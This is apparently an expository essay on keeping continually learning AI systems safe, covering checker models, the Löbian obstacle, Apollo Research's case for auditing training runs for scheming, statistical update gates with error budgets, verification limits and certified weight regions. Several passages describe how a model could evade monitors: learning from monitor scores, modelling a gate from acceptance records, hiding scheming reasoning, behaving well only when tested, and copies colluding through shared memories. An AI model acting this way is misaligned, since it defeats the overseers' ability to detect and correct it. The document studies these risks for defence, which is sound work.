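The checker could be an AI model with fixed weights. Its standards don't drift, so its scores are comparable from year to year. But the system it watches keeps learning, and a checker frozen today may not be able to judge the safety of code that uses a programming tool released two years from now. Overseers also have reason to withhold the system's memories from a trusted checker, since the memories might influence it, but without them the checker may lack the background to interpret what the system is doing.

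The system may also learn to get past the checker. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent that sees a monitor's scores and learns from them is in effect training to evade it. Hiding the scores helps, but Moser and colleagues note that even a record of which updates the gate accepted would help someone build a model of the gate. That record is hard to hide completely in a system that keeps only accepted updates.

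A checker that also learns could keep up with the system, but its own updates would need checking, and so would the updates of anything that checks them. A copy of the system would have the same abilities and memories, but it could also share the system's faults. If the medical assistant's concept of honesty has changed, the copy's has probably changed with it, and the two will agree. Shared memories might also let a dishonest system and its copy cooperate in ways that people can't see. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a self-modifying agent's state as including its memory, its learning algorithm and the rule for accepting changes. An agent that can edit everything in its state can therefore edit that rule, so overseers should keep the rule somewhere the agent can't write to.

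The chain of checkers has to end with people or with something that doesn't change. A workable compromise might be to update the checker rarely and have people examine each new version thoroughly. A checker that changes once a month needs only 120 examinations in ten years, and it can serve a million copies of the system. Overseers could also keep the old checkers and look into any case where the old and new ones give different results.

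### The Löbian obstacle

If a system is to become more capable than any outside checker, perhaps each version could check the next by proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this idea in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of a similar agent, which approves another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version, in which each agent builds a more intelligent successor that must still be trustworthy.

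Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider a parent agent that acts only when it can prove the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The parent tries to build a child agent that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It can't list everything the child will do, because a cleverer child will think of actions that the parent hasn't. But it can confirm from the child's code that the child will never act without a proof of safety in T.

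The parent still has to get from "T proves this action is safe" to "this action is safe". If we write □φ for "T proves φ", the parent needs the rule □φ → φ for every statement φ about the child's actions. Because the parent also reasons in T, it would have to prove this rule within T. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ". Any theory strong enough for arithmetic contains sentences that refer to themselves in this way.

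1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T can reason about its own proofs, so it also proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T can check any proof of L, so it proves □L → □□L. Together with line 2, this gives □L → □φ.
4. Now suppose T also has the rule the parent wants, □φ → φ. Then □L → φ.
5. Line 4 is exactly what L means, so T has proved L.
6. T can check that proof, so it proves □L, and line 4 then gives φ.

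The argument works for any φ, including "0 = 1". So if T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it, T would also prove "0 = 1". T could then prove anything, so its proofs would be no use for showing that an action is safe.

One way around this is to give the child a weaker theory, because an agent can use its own theory to justify trusting a weaker one. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that each agent in the sequence then has to reason in a weaker theory than the one before. A system that started with 3,650 levels of trust and used one a day would have none left after ten years, and its later versions could also prove less mathematics.

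Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid the decline. In the first, every theory in an endless sequence trusts the next one on a condition that T can prove for each number separately but not for all numbers at once. The sequence is consistent, but its theories prove the false statement that standard set theory contains a contradiction. In the second, the theory includes an unknown number k and trusts its own proofs only while k is above zero. If the child proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent concludes that it is safe for k − 1. Mathematicians outside the system know that k can be as large as they like, but the agents never know this. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver calls such constructions clever but nonstandard, and suggests limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite so that it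 would have less to prove.

Later researchers mostly looked for a guarantee weaker than full proof, or for a different logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way, and offers two that don't. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that accepts approximate trust in its successor over a limited period. One of the few people still working on tiling has lost interest in the logical approach and now prefers results about probabilities. Another proposal is to keep the learning algorithm fixed and let everything else change, as most products that learn after release already do. The objection is that nobody knows how to rule out goal-directed processes inside a trained network that would act to change the algorithm.

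The case for proof is that a system that modifies itself a billion times needs far more confidence in each change than ordinary reasoning can provide. Hibbard replies that a proof about the outside world starts from assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. This seems right for language models, whose safety depends on what people say to them. The obstacle to proof also applies only when an agent tries to prove that reasoning as strong as its own is sound. An outside checker with a stronger theory avoids it, which is another reason to keep the checker separate from the system.

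### Outside assessment of a whole training run

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in 2026 that outside assessors should examine entire training runs as well as finished models. It is concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. A finished model can escape detection if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and people can't follow its reasoning. Apollo thinks both are more likely at the end of training than in the middle. A model that is new to gaming its training will probably have to write out the idea in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. With practice it may no longer need to, especially if training rewards short reasoning.

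Apollo sees a possible early sign of this in its tests for covert behaviour, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 mentioned being in a test less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may recognise tests so easily that it doesn't need to say so, though Apollo offers this only as a plausible explanation. Apollo estimates a more than about 50% chance that scheming would be visible during training and much harder to see afterwards.

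Assessors could begin by testing intermediate checkpoints, which requires no access to the training data. With more access, they could inspect the data, the simulated tasks and the reward signals, and review a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. Apollo considers the log important because a series of sensible fixes can add up to something harmful. For example, if a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer examples, the model may learn to produce reasoning that doesn't alarm anyone.

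Apollo says developers have little commercial reason to look for scheming that users never notice, and can't easily convince outsiders without revealing trade secrets. Apollo plans to carry out, and possibly sell, assessments for scheming, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about incentives holds no matter who does the assessments.

The assessors' job would change considerably if training continued after release. Apollo expects its assessments not to delay releases because assessors can work during training. But when a model learns in use, people are already using each checkpoint while assessors study it. The assessors would have to either become part of the gate, which would slow it down, or accept that some of their warnings will come too late. They would also need to read training data drawn from customers' conversations and code, which the developer may have no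 right to show them.

One of Apollo's ideas for limiting access suits continual learning rather well. Assessors would pick two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently, and see only the data from between them. For Composer, that could mean the data from a single five-hour cycle. If there were a million personal copies, assessors could do this for only a sample of them.

The repair log would also keep growing, and each repair would add to the pressure on the model to look acceptable. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much pressure is too much, even in a run of ordinary length. An assessor who arrived in the third year would need the checkpoints, reasoning and repair log from the first year, because that may be the only period in which the model wrote down what it was doing.

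## Setting an error budget for an endless series of approvals

Any gate that relies on testing will sometimes approve an update it should have rejected. Suppose a model is updated once a day for ten years, and each of the 3,650 updates independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly approved. The chance of no wrong approvals is 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 2.6%, so the chance of at least one is about 97%. A gate with a tenth of that error rate would reach the same 97% after a hundred years. For any fixed chance of error ε, the chance of n updates without a mistake is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

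The inductive argument fails if even one approval is wrong, so a low average error rate isn't enough. Overseers can instead set an error budget, the highest probability they will tolerate of ever accepting an unsafe update, and divide it among all the checks.

### Dividing a fixed budget among endless checks

Let δₙ be the gate's false acceptance rate at step n, meaning the probability that it accepts the update given that the update is unsafe. A wrong approval needs an unsafe update as well as a mistaken gate, so its probability at step n is at most δₙ. The probability of at least one wrong approval can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent:

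P(ever accepting an unsafe update) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

With a budget of 5%, overseers need an endless list of positive numbers that add up to 0.05. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, so this schedule works:

δₙ = (6/π²) × 0.05 / n²

The drawback is that later checks have to be far more reliable than earlier ones. Suppose the invariant is that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the gate accepts an update only if the updated model passes all m fresh test cases. A model that violates the invariant would pass with probability at most 0.9999ᵐ. Setting this equal to δₙ gives m ≈ 10,000 × ln(1/δₙ).

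| Step | Permitted false acceptance rate | Fresh test cases needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3% | 35,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 330,000 | 127,000 |
| 3,650 | 1 in 440 million | 199,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 33 trillion | 311,000 |

The number of cases per check grows only with the logarithm of the step number, so the millionth check needs about nine times as many cases as the first. Ten years of daily checks would take about 650 million cases. If the overseers knew in advance there would be exactly 3,650 updates, they could split the error budget equally and use 112,000 cases per check, or about 410 million in total.

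A test that allows no failures rejects more good updates as it gets longer. Suppose an update fails once in 100,000 conversations, a tenth as often as the standard allows. It would have a 70% chance of passing the first check, a 14% chance of passing the last check of the tenth year, and a 4% chance of passing the millionth. Allowing a few failures could avoid this, but would require even more test cases.

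Personal copies make the error budget much harder to meet. If a million copies each had their own 5% budget, up to 50,000 might be expected to accept an unsafe update. Splitting a single 5% budget equally among all the copies' daily checks for ten years would require about 250,000 cases per check. That is only about twice as many as one central model needs, but there would be a million times as many checks, and one cent a day per copy would cover only a small fraction of their cost.

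### Looking at results as they arrive

These calculations fix the number of test cases in advance, but an engineer watching the results come in will want to stop once they look good, which invalidates an ordinary statistical test. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies of two groups that did not differ. The simulated researchers checked the data up to 100 times and stopped if they saw a p-value below 0.05. That threshold should give a false positive in 5% of studies, but with repeated checks it gave one in 37.6%. A test designed for repeated checks gave one in 2.2%.

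That test used an e-value, which measures evidence by how much money an imaginary gambler has. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the update is unacceptable, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. The gate can therefore check the total after every test case and accept the update as soon as it reaches that amount. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

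Suppose a gambler bets against the claim that a model fails at least 1 time in 10,000. If the gambler stakes everything on every case, each pass multiplies the money by 1/0.9999 and the first failure loses it all. Reaching the step 1 target of $33 then takes about 35,000 passes in a row, so the test that allows no failures is the e-value of a gambler who stakes everything. A gambler who stakes only half the money each time needs about 70,000 passes, but a failure only halves the money, which adds about 14,000 cases to the wait.

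### Gates with a lifetime budget

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines tests of this kind with a lifetime error budget. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with statistical evidence that a candidate version scores higher than the current one on a chosen measure.

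The system first freezes the candidate, the scoring rule and the method for drawing test cases. It then opens a numbered attempt and reserves that attempt's share of the error budget before any results come in. Both versions answer the same cases, and the candidate replaces the current version only if the evidence crosses the threshold. A failed attempt still uses up its share, because otherwise a developer could keep retrying until a bad candidate passed by chance. The evaluator and the record of how much budget has been used stay where the candidate can't edit them.

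One schedule gives attempt k a share of δ/[k(k + 1)], where δ is the whole error budget. The shares add up to δ because each equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so all but the first term cancel. Wu and colleagues tried this schedule with an image classifier and a 5% budget. The first candidate, trained with smaller adjustments to its weights, raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 randomly drawn images, and the gate accepted it. The second corrected 401 of the current version's errors but introduced 405 new ones, so the gate rejected it. Those two attempts used two-thirds of the budget, leaving one-third for all later attempts.

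Simulations of the Statistical Gödel Machine give mixed evidence on whether the lifetime budget is worth having. In one, the system chose settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. A gate that used only eight test tasks made at least one bad approval in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none in 2,000 runs and ended with slightly better settings, but used about nine times as many evaluations. However, a gate that tested every candidate at a flat 5% level, with no lifetime budget, also made no bad approvals and used fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

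In a second set of simulations, the lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with a bad approval from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Almost all the bad approvals it prevented were of updates that had no effect, so preventing them did little good. The budget also blocked useful updates. When the largest available improvements were small, the gate with a lifetime budget accepted about 0.3 useful updates per run, compared with 1.3 for the flat 5% gate. With at most 512 observations per attempt, the lifetime-budget gate's chance of confirming such an improvement was below 5% by the tenth attempt, and even the best possible test would have reached only 15%.

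Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this gate in a system called SEA. SEA leaves its language model frozen and changes the harness, which is the prompts, tools and other software around the model. Its budget shrinks more slowly than 1/n²:

δₖ = δ₀ / (Z × k × log²(k + 1)), with Z ≈ 3.39

Here δ₀ is the whole error budget, and Z makes the shares add up to it. Setting Z to 2, which Sengupta describes as the obvious choice, instead of 3.39 would use 1.69 times the budget, so an intended 5% would become about 8.5%. Under SEA's schedule, the millionth check in the earlier test without failures would need about 233,000 cases instead of 311,000.

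SEA's gate runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and cautiously estimates the improvement. It then subtracts an allowance for how the edit changes the data the agent encounters. If the error budget runs out, the gate keeps the old harness.

In a trial on 52 programming tasks with only this gate switched on, it accepted no edits. That run still solved 36 tasks, more than any other arrangement in the trial, while a separate run of the unchanged system solved 29. This seven-task difference between identical systems illustrates why a gate needs so much evidence. Sengupta left the gate out of the full system because one round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for everything else.

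### Tolerating a proportion of bad approvals

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) relaxes the guarantee in response to this caution. Its gate, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of accepted updates that are worse than the version they replace by at least a set margin. In the paper's experiments, the limit was 30% and the margin was 10 percentage points.

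TRUST can make its test more lenient as it accepts more updates, because one more mistake would make up a smaller proportion of the total. At each round, it chooses what fraction ρ of the remaining error budget B to use. If it has accepted R updates so far, it runs the test at level ρ × B × (R + 1), up to a cap. After nine acceptances, using the same amount of the budget therefore makes the test ten times as lenient as it would have been before the first. A language model uses the history to suggest how much of the budget to use on each candidate. Bad suggestions can waste the budget, but they don't affect the guarantee.

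Gao and colleagues compared five gates on agents that revised their own harnesses for 30 rounds, using three benchmarks, two language models and 200 validation examples. A greedy gate accepted any update that raised the validation score, and on average 46% of the updates it accepted brought no real improvement, compared with 3% for TRUST. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate accepted only three updates in total across 60 runs, which left most of their agents unchanged.

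The greedy gate's agents still did surprisingly well, gaining 23.6 percentage points on average, compared with 24.8 for TRUST. When updates affect only performance, a later good approval can make up for a bad one, so limiting the proportion of mistakes is sensible. That kind of limit doesn't suit the inductive argument, though, because a limit of 30% would allow 30 bad approvals in every hundred.

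To stay safe, overseers therefore have to accept that the error budget may run low. If the nth approval gets a share proportional to 1/n², the shares never reach zero, but later ones may be too small for any practical test to satisfy. The system then stops learning even though nobody has decided that it should. Starting a fresh 5% budget every year would keep it learning, but would allow up to a 50% chance of a wrong approval over ten years.

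### Small losses that add up

Even if every approval decision is correct, small permitted losses in quality can build up, a problem called bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, while the US Food and Drug Administration was considering letting manufacturers make updates under plans it had approved in advance. They call an update acceptable if no quality measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves.

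ContaCT, for example, is software that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. It found 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of scans without one. Suppose the standard lets an update lower either rate by up to one percentage point. One update could lower the first rate by 1 point and raise the second by 0.1 points, and the next could do the reverse. After ten such pairs, the software would find only 78% of blockages and correctly clear 80% of scans without one, even though every update met the standard.

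In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that tested each candidate at a fixed error level against either the current version or the original. Testing against the original limits how far the software's performance can fall, but later updates can still erase all earlier gains, and the errors of repeated tests still add up. The researchers then designed two policies that compare candidates with earlier approved versions and track the accumulated risk. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits the proportion of approvals that are bad. Both controlled bio-creep in the simulations while blocking few additional useful updates.

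TRUST is vulnerable to the same problem. It compares each candidate with the current version, so an update that loses 9 points doesn't count as a bad approval, and several such losses could add up. A fixed standard would prevent this. Overseers could then use the comparison with the current version only to decide whether an acceptable update is worth having.

### Reusing test cases

So far each check has used fresh cases. These can be expensive, especially in medicine, where doctors may have to label every scan. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) explains what goes wrong when developers reuse the same cases. They see the results, adjust their next version in response, and gradually fit it to the peculiarities of the test, so a version can score well without being any better for new patients.

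One solution is for the gate to reveal only whether it accepted the update. The first test involves one candidate. The developer's second candidate can depend on the first answer, so there are two possible second candidates, four possible third candidates, and so on. For T updates there are 2ᵀ − 1 possible candidates, including those the developer never builds. The guarantee holds if the gate divides its budget among all of them. With ten updates, each test gets 1/1,023 of the budget.

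The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible candidates, so a gate could certify a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for each of 3,650 updates, with a 5% budget, using a permanent set of about 25 million cases. Using fresh cases for each update would take about 410 million in total. Reuse saves only on collecting cases, because every candidate has to run on all 25 million. That means 92 billion runs instead of 410 million, so reuse is a poor choice for a language model if running the tests costs more than writing them. The cases also have to stay secret, because the count of possible candidates no longer holds if the gate reports scores or shows developers the failures.

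Feng and colleagues recycle the budget by passing an update's share on to later tests when the gate approves it. A correct approval uses none of the permitted risk. After a wrong one, the event the budget was meant to prevent has already happened, so later mistakes don't count as further failures of the guarantee. In their experiments, recycling let the gate approve substantially more useful updates while keeping errors within the limit.

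In the extreme case, developers who expect every update to pass can assign the whole 5% error budget to the first update and transfer it to the next after each approval. Every check then needs only about 30,000 fresh cases, however long the series becomes. But the first rejection leaves no budget for later updates, and it might come soon. If the test allows no failures, even an update ten times better than required would be rejected about a quarter of the time, so a series of such updates would end after about four on average.

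TRUST handles reuse differently, by raising its standard of evidence according to how likely each case is to have appeared before. In one experiment, 23% of the updates it accepted without this correction brought no improvement, and a strong correction reduced that share to zero. The guarantee holds only if the correction is strong enough, but Gao and colleagues have no way to calculate the right strength from the data.

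### Scrivens's ceiling

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep the total risk finite and still let a system improve forever. This requires two conditions, where TPRₙ is the probability that the gate accepts the update at step n, given that it is safe:

- The sum of all δₙ is finite.
- The sum of all TPRₙ is infinite.

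Scrivens proves that a large class of gates can't meet both requirements. These gates calculate a fixed set of features from each update, such as a few numbers that a probe reads from the new weights, and accept the update if the features fall in some region A. Let P⁺ be the distribution of the features among safe updates and P⁻ their distribution among unsafe ones. The ratio L(x) measures how much more common the features x are among safe updates than unsafe ones. The proof assumes that the two distributions overlap, so that L doesn't become too large too often.

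1. The chance of accepting a safe update is TPR = P⁺(A), which equals the integral of L over A with respect to P⁻.
2. By Hölder's inequality, for any α > 1, this integral is at most (∫ Lᵅ dP⁻)^(1/α) × P⁻(A)^(1 − 1/α).
3. P⁻(A) is the false acceptance rate δ. Writing C for the factor that contains L, and β for 1 − 1/α, gives TPR ≤ C × δ^β.
4. Suppose δₙ = c/nᵖ with p > 1. The sum of all TPRₙ is then at most C × c^β times the sum of 1/n^(pβ), which is finite if pβ > 1. Choosing α larger than p/(p − 1) ensures this, provided C is finite for that α.

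A gate that almost never accepts unsafe updates must accept only those with features that are very rare among unsafe updates. Because the distributions overlap, those features eventually become rare among safe updates too. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Under the 5% schedule above, the bound limits the expected number of useful acceptances in an endless series to less than one, even if every proposal is safe.

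Scrivens also calculates a ceiling for a finite number of steps. Suppose the false acceptance rates may add up to 1 over a million steps. The best plan is to divide this equally, allowing a rate of one in a million at each step. For the two bell curves, the gate's threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the centre for unsafe updates, which is 3.75 above the centre for safe ones. Only about 87 in a million safe updates exceed it, so the ceiling is about 87 useful acceptances in a million steps. The ceiling is 33 for 10,000 steps and 9 for 100, so lengthening the series adds very few useful acceptances.

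The theorem has an exception for schedules that shrink very slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), for which both sums can behave as required. SEA's schedule is of this type. The exception has little practical value because the ceiling of 87 holds for any way of dividing the same budget over a million steps. Scrivens's solution is to stop classifying updates and accept only those that stay within a small region around a checkpoint proved safe.

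### How far the ceiling applies

Scrivens counts every proposal as safe when adding up the benefits and as unsafe when adding up the risk. The real risk also depends on how often proposals are unsafe. If a share q of proposals are unsafe, the expected number of unsafe acceptances is the sum of q × δₙ, so a small q allows a much more lenient gate. In the table, the bell curves are still one standard deviation apart, and the limit is one expected unsafe acceptance in a million steps.

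| Share of proposals that are unsafe | Ceiling on useful acceptances |
|---|---:|
| Scrivens's accounting | 87 |
| 10% | 490 |
| 1% | 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 18,000 |

The ceiling rises about two-hundredfold if only one proposal in a thousand is unsafe. But overseers rarely know this share, and an attacker who influences the training data can raise it. A gate designed for the last row would accept about 1,000 unsafe updates if all proposals became unsafe. A low share also doesn't affect the theorem about endless series, because multiplying every δₙ by the same q can't make an infinite sum finite.

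Collecting more evidence at each step avoids the bound. Suppose one test separates safe from unsafe updates by one standard deviation. The average of m independent tests separates them by √m standard deviations, so 23 tests give a separation of about 4.8. That is enough to accept just over half of the safe updates while keeping the false acceptance rate at one in a million. Over a million steps, the ceiling on accepted safe updates rises from 87 to more than 500,000.

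The same approach works for an endless series. Under the 1/n² schedule, a gate can keep accepting half of the safe updates if the number of tests per step grows in proportion to log n. Both of Scrivens's conditions then hold. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof needs a single finite C for all steps, and C grows as the tests become more informative. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for gates that collect a bounded amount of evidence at each attempt, and they note that a gate can avoid this limit by increasing the evidence it collects.

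Scrivens concludes that any safety approach based on classifying updates faces a fundamental ceiling. This is right for a gate that makes a single fixed measurement, but too broad for one that can run as many fresh tests as it needs. The real separation may also be much smaller than one standard deviation. Scrivens reports separations between 0.06 and 0.09 in three physical control systems, which would lower the ceiling from 87 to less than 2.

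More tests don't help against a deceptive model that behaves well whenever it might be under test, because the separation between its test results and an aligned model's is zero.

### What the tests have to measure

All these guarantees need a property the gate can measure. The Statistical Gödel Machine and TRUST both compare average scores between 0 and 1. An average can hide rare disasters, as a closeness limit can. With 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate just below 1 in 10,000 would still mean almost 10,000 failures a day. To certify a rate below 1 in 100 million, the gate would need about 350 million cases at step 1 and 3.1 billion at step one million. Even then, it would count only the failures the scoring rule recognises.

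The test cases also have to represent how people will use the model. Feng, Emerson and Simon assumed that the patient population stayed the same and that the data collected after approval represented it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for preventing bio-creep can control errors only if all the data come independently from one unchanging distribution, and looks for approval rules that can handle a changing one.

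A model that learns from its users is especially likely to break this assumption, because it can change what they ask. As people come to trust a coding assistant, they may give it larger jobs with less supervision, and last month's requests would then be a poor test of how it will handle next month's. Sengupta's gate includes an allowance for such effects, but someone has to guess a number that determines the size of the allowance. Sengupta also leaves open whether the guarantee holds when an agent shapes its own data.

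Passing more tests of the old kind doesn't help with this. If 1% of future conversations are of a kind that never appears in the test set, a model could pass all 311,000 cases at step one million and still fail that entire 1%. Its true failure rate would then be at least 1 in 100 instead of the certified 1 in 10,000.

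## Limiting updates so that no data can break the property

A gate that tests every update could make a mistake each time. Overseers can avoid this by proving once that every weight setting in a region is acceptable, then keeping the weights inside that region after every update. The model can then learn from any data, because the proof already covers any weights it could reach.

### Safety whatever the data

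Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define what such a method has to achieve. Let θ be the model's current weights. An update mechanism M takes in a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. A function φ scores how badly the model handles an input x with correct answer y. In their experiments the average of φ is simply the error rate. M is a δ-safe update mechanism if

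for every D′: E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

Here E is the average over inputs from the task that overseers want to protect, and δ is the worst average they will accept. This δ is a limit on the model's behaviour, unlike δₙ in the previous section, which was a gate's false acceptance rate.

This requirement is very strong because it must hold for every D′, including data that an attacker designed to do harm. It doesn't guarantee how well the model learns from D′, since no such guarantee is possible for arbitrary data. D′ can also be empty, so the original model must already meet the limit. A mechanism that never changes the model is therefore δ-safe, and the difficulty is finding one that also allows useful learning.

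A certified region is a connected set of weight settings that includes θ and in which every setting has an average score of δ or less. If training moves the weights outside the region, the developer replaces them with the nearest setting inside, a step called projection. This works with any training method, because the proof depends only on where the weights end up.

Finding the largest possible region is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one with a simple shape. Their algorithms use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit, so projection only has to clip each weight to its limits. A zonotope, another simple shape, has flat sides that can slant, so it can represent rules such as "this weight may fall if that one rises".

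### A box for two weights

A simple example is a filter that checks each request for two warning signs. It adds w₁ to the request's score if the first sign is present and w₂ if the second is, and blocks the request if the score is at least 1. After training, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The overseers require the filter to block every request with both signs. Such a request currently scores 3.

Let h₁ and h₂ be the distances that the two weights may move in either direction. The lowest score that a request with both signs could get is

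(2 − h₁) + (1 − h₂) = 3 − h₁ − h₂

This must be at least 1, so h₁ + h₂ can be at most 2. The box with the largest area has h₁ = h₂ = 1, which lets w₁ range from 1 to 3 and w₂ from 0 to 2.

Suppose attackers supply data that push both weights to −5. Clipping raises them to 1 and 0. A request with both signs then scores 1, the lowest score any data could give it, and the filter still blocks it.

The box also rules out some harmless updates. Suppose the filter learns from new data to block requests that have only the second sign, and training moves the weights to 0 and 3. Those weights meet the original requirement, but they are outside the box, so clipping changes them to 1 and 2. A zonotope with one side along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 could have allowed 0 and 3.

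The clipped filter blocks requests with only the second sign, and the overseers may want to protect that property too. Blocking these requests requires w₂ to be at least 1. A box around the current weights could let w₂ range from 1 to 3 and leave w₁ unlimited. To preserve both properties, the filter must stay in the intersection of the two boxes, where w₁ is between 1 and 3 and w₂ is between 1 and 2. The intersection has half the area of the original box. Each further requirement leaves the region the same size or makes it smaller.

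### Computing a box for a network

For a neural network, a program has to work out the worst behavior that any setting in the box could produce. Interval bound propagation does this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In the filter's first box, for example, a request with both signs has a score between 1 and 5. The true output always lies within the calculated range, and finding that range takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

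The range can be much too wide, though, because the method ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, a number minus itself is always 0, but if the number lies between 1 and 3, the method gives a range from −2 to 2. These errors grow with each layer.

The program also has to search for a large box. One way to measure size is to add up the logarithms of the half-widths. For the two-weight filter, the search then uses the formula

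L = log h₁ + log h₂ + λ(2 − h₁ − h₂)

The program adjusts h₁ and h₂ to increase L, which favours larger boxes. The number λ sets the penalty for breaking the limit. The program raises λ when the box is too large and lowers it when the box is smaller than the limit allows. The search converges to h₁ = h₂ = λ = 1, the box found above. Mathematicians call this a primal-dual method.

With a real network the search may stop slightly outside the limit, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues verify the final box separately. They also found that the largest box is often not the most useful, because the search tends to let weights that hardly matter change a lot while leaving almost no room for the weights that the next task needs. So they save several boxes during the search and choose among them when the new data arrive.

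*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) introduced an earlier method of this kind, InterContiNet. It gives each weight an interval and, when training on a new task, keeps the weights inside the intervals left by the last one. It starts with wide intervals and shrinks them until the model is accurate enough. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the intervals were prone to collapse, leaving little room to learn. They also point out that InterContiNet does not account for having only a limited number of test cases.

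### Experiments with images and text

In the image experiments, models learned five tasks in turn. One series used pairs of handwritten digits, and another used pairs of pictures such as cats and trucks. The certified method was generally competitive with established ways of reducing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. It took 43 seconds to train on two handwritten-digit tasks, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

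A further experiment shows how much confinement can reduce accuracy. In the hardest version of the digit test, the model has to recognise every digit learned so far without being told which pair an image came from. After certifying the first pair, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the second. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first pair raised this to 39%, because it left the other weights more room to change. Accuracy reached 73% when the researchers used a sample of the second task to choose which weights to leave free and froze the other 82.5%. Results varied widely between runs. A developer could collect such a sample before adding a new language, but probably not when users decide what the model learns.

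For hate speech, the researchers used text representations from five existing language models, which they left unchanged. They trained a single layer on top to recognise hateful comments, certified a region for that layer, and then trained it on five other datasets. The guaranteed accuracy on the original comments was often substantial, while accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than without the limits. The multilingual experiment did the same for a classifier that judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, starting with English and moving on to other languages in an eight-language dataset. Accuracy on the new languages was comparable to that of a standard method without guarantees. The results are useful for companies that moderate content, but the proof covers only one layer of a classifier, not a language model that writes.

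### Agents on a frozen lake

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and reward. In one test, an agent must cross a frozen lake of 16 squares without falling into a hole. The researchers list every square where some move could lead into a hole, along with the safe moves from that square. They then certify a region of weights in which the agent's preferred move is safe on every listed square.

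The network's preferred move is the one it gives the highest probability. If a square has M safe moves and their total probability is greater than M/(M + 1), the most likely safe move has a probability above 1/(M + 1) and every unsafe move has a probability below that, so the preferred move is safe. The program can therefore use the total probability of the safe moves, which changes smoothly as the weights change.

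The agent next learned a second map with holes in different places. The table shows how it then performed on the first map, averaged over ten runs. The penalty method discourages changes to weights that mattered earlier, but doesn't forbid them.

| Training on the second map | Listed squares with a safe move | Trips without a fall | Trips reaching the goal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 0% |
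| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 30% |
| Certified region | 100% | 100% | 90% |

All three agents learned the second map perfectly, so confinement did not reduce performance there. On larger lakes, of up to 64 squares, the certified agent did slightly worse than the others on the new map. An average across squares can also be misleading. In the first row, the agent chose safely on 88% of the squares but fell on 90% of its trips, presumably because one of the bad squares was on its usual route.

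The guarantee covers only the holes on the first map. It also requires a finite list of situations and an agent that always takes the action it scores highest. Chatbots usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so they would fail to meet the second condition even if someone could list every possible conversation.

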